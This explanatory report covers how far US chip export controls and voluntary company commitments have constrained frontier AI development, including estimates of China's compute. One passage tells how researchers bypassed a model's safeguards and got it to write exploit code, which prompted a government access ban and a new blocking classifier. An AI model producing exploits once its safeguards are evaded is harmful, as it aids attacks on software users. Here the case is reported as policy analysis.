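# Export controls and voluntary commitments: how far they have constrained frontier AI development

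## What export controls and voluntary commitments are meant to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so older models stop qualifying as newer ones surpass them. Sixteen companies adopted a similar definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their text, which defines frontier models as those that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Companies that train models at or near this level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

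Governments have tried to govern frontier AI mainly through export controls and voluntary commitments. An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item or a technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules and decides on licences. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that AI models run on and the machines that make them.

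A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Seven American AI companies made a set of them at the White House in July 2023. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Three years later, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reported that several states had passed laws on AI safety, while Congress was still considering a federal bill.

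### Why governments control chips and not algorithms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures and code that turn data into a trained model). All three need skilled people. Compute matters because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Since about 2010, the compute used to train the largest models has doubled roughly every six months.

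A developer needs all of these inputs, but a government can easily control only one of them, chips. Chips are physical objects. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Large installations are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Inspectors can also count chips, and because each type has a known speed, analysts can add different types together. They commonly state the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

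Advanced AI chips also come from a small number of makers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the finest circuit patterns. Chip design is nearly as concentrated. *Beyond Chips*, a review by the policy institute American Action Forum that draws on Stanford's AI Index, reports that Nvidia chips supplied 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent.

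This concentration helps the United States apply its laws far outside its borders. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, a legal note on the 2022 rules, points out that all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. Washington can therefore claim authority over chips made in Taiwan, but it still needs its allies. American Action Forum puts the American share of value added in chipmaking equipment at 41 percent, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each, and warns that foreign suppliers can fill the gap when only the United States restricts its own.

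Algorithms can't be controlled this way because of what is called the copy problem. Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can download it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Trained models fall in between. A company can keep a model on its own servers and refuse access to customers, which is how the Trump administration could restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in 2026. But if the company releases the model's parameters or someone steals them, they can be copied as easily as a published algorithm.

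Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue for governing compute but acknowledge its limits. A satellite image can show a data centre but not which models run inside it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Operators can block users, but they can also give access to users anywhere with an internet connection.

### Keeping a rival behind, or making developers safer

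The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the first chip rules a military justification. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it said that China used these chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier, in a speech on 16 September 2022 quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. He said that the United States had formerly tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

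The 2022 rules changed the aim of US export controls. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the older policy as blocking technology with a likely military use, or technology whose transfer would lose the United States its advantage in commercial fields with military applications. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* interprets the 2022 rules as an attempt to dramatically slow Chinese development, if not freeze it.

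Export controls therefore have two aims, and each needs its own evidence. Judging the American lead means comparing the best Chinese chips and models with the best American ones. Judging the military aim requires knowing what the Chinese armed forces have, and they may not need much compute. Sastry and colleagues write that specialised military AI can be dangerous at small scale and that compute controls are poorly suited to catching it. China could fall years behind at the frontier and its army could still run all the targeting software it wanted.

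Voluntary commitments, by contrast, are meant to make developers more careful. The seven companies that made commitments in 2023 grouped their promises under safety, security and trust, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other "trusted actors".

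Success at one of these aims is not evidence of success at another. Keeping all advanced chips out of China would not stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, and American companies could keep all their promises without affecting the Chinese army's supply of chips. Zhipu.ai, a developer in Beijing, was a target of both policies. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the British and South Korean governments announced its promise to build frontier models responsibly. The American government was already trying to deny it the chips to build them. Seven months earlier, BIS had issued a rule against exporting advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

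### The main dates

Rules and voluntary commitments have alternated since 2022, and some did not last long. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and dropped it four months later. The rule would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government early access to new models. The access period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and is 30 days in the final text.

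The latest documents have "super intelligence" in their titles because Trump directed the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to write that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the term in its announcement of the newest chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

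| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | ANSI |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the chip rules to exports to third countries for Chinese companies | National Law Review |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | AGORA |
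| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | The Vanguard USA |
| May 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | National Law Review |
| June 2026 | Trump encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release | Washington Technology |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Mascellino |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on renting advanced chips abroad takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

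### From a rule to a result

A rule or a promise affects AI only through a chain of events with four links.

| Link | Export control | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or promise | BIS issues a licence requirement and enforces it | Companies sign a text |
| Behaviour | Sellers refuse the sale or apply for a licence | Companies write policies and run tests |
| Input | Chinese developers have fewer chips | Models get more testing, and outsiders get more information |
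| Result | Chinese models are weaker or come later | Models pose less risk |

Export controls, unlike voluntary commitments, depend on the conduct of a third party. BIS aims to restrict Chinese buyers but mostly has to act on sellers, who would often rather make the sale.

A policy can fail at any step between the written rule and its intended effect. The AI Diffusion Rule failed at the first step, the rule itself. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books until a November 2026 rule rescinded it (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule existed for nearly two years without exporters having to fear it.

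Companies that signed the Seoul commitments undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that by December 2025 twenty companies had made this commitment and twelve had published a policy. Ten of those twelve were among the sixteen original signatories. METR counted no policy from the other six, ten months after the deadline.

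In the mid-2020s, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but it appeared free to rent time on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, a practice known as remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. A chip seller, a data centre and a Chinese customer could therefore all believe they were complying, even though the customer got the compute.

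The last link, from fewer chips to slower AI progress, is the hardest to judge. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, finds that the controls badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. It cites the US Commerce Secretary's testimony that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 of them in 2025. China reportedly imported about a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips legally in 2024. Yet the commentary concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models' improvement.

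### What would have happened anyway

That conclusion, like every claim about these policies' effects, depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

Suppose that the best Chinese model trails the best American one by six months, some years after the chip rules began. The effect of the rules is the lag that we see minus the lag that there would have been:

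- If Chinese developers would have trailed by six months anyway, the rules had no effect.
- If they would have trailed by two months, the rules added four.
- If they would have been three months ahead, the rules were worth nine.
- If they would have trailed by eight months, because only a shortage of chips drove their engineers to find more efficient methods, the rules shortened the lag by two.

The observed lag is six months in every case. A lag that stays constant for years is just as ambiguous, since it might otherwise have shrunk or grown.

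SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. AI Frontiers argues that, had the sale gone through, SMIC would have bought more machines, state money would have followed, and the company would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Unlike the blocked sale, this projection is conjecture, though it is plausible.

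Its reasoning about models is weaker. It notes that Chinese and American models score about equally on benchmarks and infers that the controls did little. But the controls could still have had a large effect if Chinese developers would otherwise have pulled ahead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chip shipments and had never been money. His statement doesn't measure the controls' effect, but it suggests that he would have done more with more chips.

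The effect of voluntary commitments is even harder to measure, because companies choose what to promise and have every reason to promise what they already do. One of the 2023 commitments was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did this. Suppose five of the seven signatories tested their models before the pledge and all seven did afterwards. All seven would be in compliance, but the pledge would have changed the conduct of at most two companies, and perhaps none, since those two might have started testing anyway. The same problem applies to the 2026 Accord, which calls for an internal team to check that safety controls work. Crowell & Moring note that many developers had internal safety teams before they signed.

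## What the United States controls: chips, chipmaking tools and model access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides largely by a chip's speed whether an exporter needs a licence to sell it to China. Unlike a promise to be careful, this rule uses numbers that anyone can check. Nvidia also knows the limits, and since 2022 it has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just short of them.

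### How a chip comes under control

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips that use different formats. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest value.

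Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but this assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, a shortcut called sparsity. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or about 990 trillion. On the same basis, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion.

- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

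The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on what was in effect total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The rule included data-transfer speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia cut its link speed to 400 GB/s, kept its processing power the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

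In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a second measure, performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). Without this second measure, buyers could have combined many small chips that each stayed under the TPP limit. Weaker data-centre chips now needed a licence, or in some cases advance notice to BIS, if they had either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

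The H20 falls just below both thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Nvidia made it by disabling much of an H100 while keeping the full 814-square-millimetre die, which lowers its performance density to 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 |
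| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | its launch |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which TPP does not measure. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model) because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. The H20 could therefore outperform the H100 on some inference work.

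Chinese companies still buy products that stay under the limits. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in 2026, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Chipmaking tools and memory

The October 2022 rules also covered chipmaking. Exporters needed a licence to send American tools to any Chinese factory that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips above set densities. Americans also needed a licence to work for such a factory or service its machines.

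Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could have supplied the restricted equipment instead, then adopted their own export controls. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In September 2023 it extended its controls to the company's best deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and print coarser patterns, and a year later to two older models.

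In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tool and added 140 names to the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS has to keep updating the list because a restricted company can set up a new company to buy on its behalf. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added no organisations since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by CSIS's count.

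Tool controls take years to have their full effect. Machines already in China keep running after a tool ban, whereas a chip ban hurts as soon as buyers run through their stocks. Chinese factories also had time to stock up on tools because the Dutch announced their 2023 measure six months before it took effect, and ASML kept delivering under existing licences until the end of that year. A new factory takes years to build and bring to full output, so blocking a machine today reduces chip output several years from now.

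Engineers can also print finer lines with older machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this technique to make 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another to move data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 BIS began to require a licence for memory stacks that move more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which covered every type of HBM then in production. The rule applies to Korean memory because Korean factories use American technology. Here too, stockpiles delayed the effect. The rule also exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so every H20 that Nvidia legally sold to China came with 96 gigabytes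 of HBM.

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and order it from a foreign factory such as TSMC. BIS therefore requires contract chipmakers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gives chipmakers fewer ways to rebut that presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer.

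### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used TPP to ration chips across most of the world. Buyers in 18 allied countries would have faced few limits. Most other countries would have received up to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for buyers that BIS had vetted. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying the chips. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models.

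Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days before, so the caps never limited any sales.

The administration was tightening the rules for China at the same time. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. The TPP limits stayed the same throughout. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

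Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, which has about half the power of its flagship Blackwell chip. The administration refused in the autumn of 2025 and had still not approved any Blackwell sales a year later, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). But in December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier.

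Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for this for months. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarises his argument that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

Their case depends on Chinese companies buying Nvidia chips in place of domestic ones. If those companies want more chips than Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers can supply together, they will buy both, and each H200 will add to China's computing power. CNA's report supports this second possibility, since it describes surging demand and says Chinese chips could not yet match the H200.

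### What an exporter must show to sell an H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Until then, BIS had reviewed H200 applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a special reason to approve. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900.

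The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial. If an exporter meets the conditions, BIS reviews the application but can still refuse it.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for Americans. Sales of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of its sales to customers in the United States for domestic use. BIS's introduction states this cap in units and the legal text states it in total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single type of chip.

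The cap is looser than it sounds because the American total includes all sales since the chip first shipped. If American customers had bought two million H200s by the time of the application, Nvidia could sell one million to China, even if Americans had since stopped buying H200s in favor of newer chips.

An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chips' processing power, memory and link speed, and may test a sample from each batch. This would catch a seller that shipped a faster chip than it had declared, but it does not establish who will use the chips.

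Customer screening requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and to describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers. If the buyer intends to rent out computing power, the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not share model weights trained on the chips with undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

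Exporters get much of this information from the buyers, so the screening depends on how well BIS checks it. Early evidence suggests that those checks are weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a company that BIS had cleared to buy H200s. The newspaper found an empty building at the company's address near Beijing, and corporate records tied the company's owners to a private equity firm that the US government had restricted in 2024. Two analysts thought that New Matrix might be a front. The newspaper counted dozens of approved companies with questionable ties.

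The government collects its 25 percent share of the proceeds through a tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains. The share is not part of the BIS rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule's testing condition requires Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States first, which makes them subject to the tariff. A direct charge on the sale to China would have conflicted with the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

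### How many H200s reached China

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Cybernews cites a Reuters report that three of them, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, could together buy more than 400,000. But Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

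By then Beijing was restricting imports of the chips by making its technology companies apply for permission, because it wanted them to rely less on American suppliers. CNA cites a July report that officials were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

The first deliveries under these import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong can satisfy both governments, because American export law treats it as part of China.

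Two people told CNA that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November. Another source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and planned no more shipments. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure that may include Hopper chips other than the H200.

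These numbers are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each. CNA's figures imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for 64,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each but doesn't account for most of the Hong Kong stock. Nvidia may not have booked those sales yet, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

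Few H200s reached mainland China after the United States permitted their sale, most likely because Beijing restricted imports. The low numbers are therefore not evidence that Washington's conditions worked. They also count against the idea that American sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since Beijing foresaw this dependence and restricted imports to avoid it. Demand remained strong, and by the end of October an H200 server in China cost about three times as much as a year earlier.

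### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a finished AI model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of such controls against a specific frontier model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

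At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

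The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But as the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

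The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If Anthropic is right, the order did not deny China any capability described in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government has not published evidence against it. Kessler told Congress only that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

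The legal basis is also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters need no public comment, and Kessler said that other departments don't necessarily review them, though they do review licence applications.

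Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One regulation the letter cites concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

A larger problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. BIS's earlier advice that cloud computing fell outside its rules also suggests that use is not export. The government's best counterargument is that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation.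 Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because BIS has said that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

The order's effect on an American developer is much easier to assess than the chip rules' effect on Chinese developers. Fable 5 was on sale when the order arrived, and within hours nobody could use it. The lasting effects are smaller. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The order restricted who could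 use the models but did not limit the training of new ones.

The export control on Anthropic may also have changed how other companies respond to government requests. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI complied without an order, though it objected to the practice becoming permanent. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the president's voluntary scheme for early access. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

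## How much computing power China has under the controls

Chinese developers had sources of compute besides the few H200s that reached the mainland in 2026. They had bought older Nvidia chips legally, and Huawei and its smaller rivals made more chips every year. Smugglers brought in restricted chips, and developers rented others in data centres abroad. Nobody publishes a reliable total, so analysts have to estimate it.

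### How analysts count a country's chips

One way to estimate computing power is from chip sales. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research institute Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips the main designers have sold. Its data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales figures show how much computing power exists, but often not where the chips went, and delivered chips can take months to install.

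Two countries' customs records of the same trade can differ widely. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

In October 2026, Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of domestic production and found that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). This ratio of about seven to one is far from settled, since 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to one. Customs records also track chips rather than their users, so China's 10 percent excludes any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

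Analysts can also add up the computing power of known data centres, but this method works poorly when applied to China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Two estimates of 2.8 million H100e

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power, made by different methods. For the first, Aqib Zakaria counted chips from every source he could identify. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives his median total as 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

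| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain because the sellers are public companies. These imports include almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because this measure, like TPP, doesn't include their fast memory. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese-made chips. The figure for rented chips is the least certain because Zakaria built it from reports of individual data centres and added an allowance for undiscovered ones.

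Without the rented chips, the total falls to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. That is 9 percent of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million, close to Epoch's 10 percent. But the two counts aren't independent, because Zakaria took many of his chip numbers from Epoch.

Nick Corvino made the second estimate by asking how much compute China's AI systems need. He added up the work they do for users, including chatbots, business software, video generation and surveillance, and estimated that it keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He then reached a national total in three steps, as ChinaTalk explains:

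- Chips that serve users are idle part of the time. If they are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work.
- Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
- Many other chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

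Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until both had finished, but their agreement is not strong confirmation because the second result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which is an informed guess. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run, yet Corvino divides it by 0.2, the share of chips that are working. If his training hours are spread over the whole year, only about 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half his published figure. Zakaria's count is therefore the better evidence, even with its wide range.

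It is also out of date, since it mostly covers chips delivered by the end of 2025. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in April, and that Chinese companies were renting roughly 1.2 million H100e of chips good enough to train the most advanced models. If both figures are right, China's total compute had reached at least six million H100e.

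### What Huawei can make

American controls on chip sales can't directly limit the part of China's computing power that comes from Chinese-made chips. Huawei designs most of these chips and depends on other companies for the two main components. SMIC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is starting to produce HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the logic dies.

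SMIC has no EUV machines and relies on repeated exposures with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometre-class chips this decade (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*).

SMIC also has to discard many dies because of defects, which are more likely to occur in a large die. In an example from Epoch, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but with the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. In Epoch's example, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 percent.

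Still, SMIC's logic dies are not the tightest limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that SMIC used a relatively small share of its capacity for Ascend dies because phone processors were better business, and that that share could change quickly.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's computing power. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, most of them without Chinese HBM.

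| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

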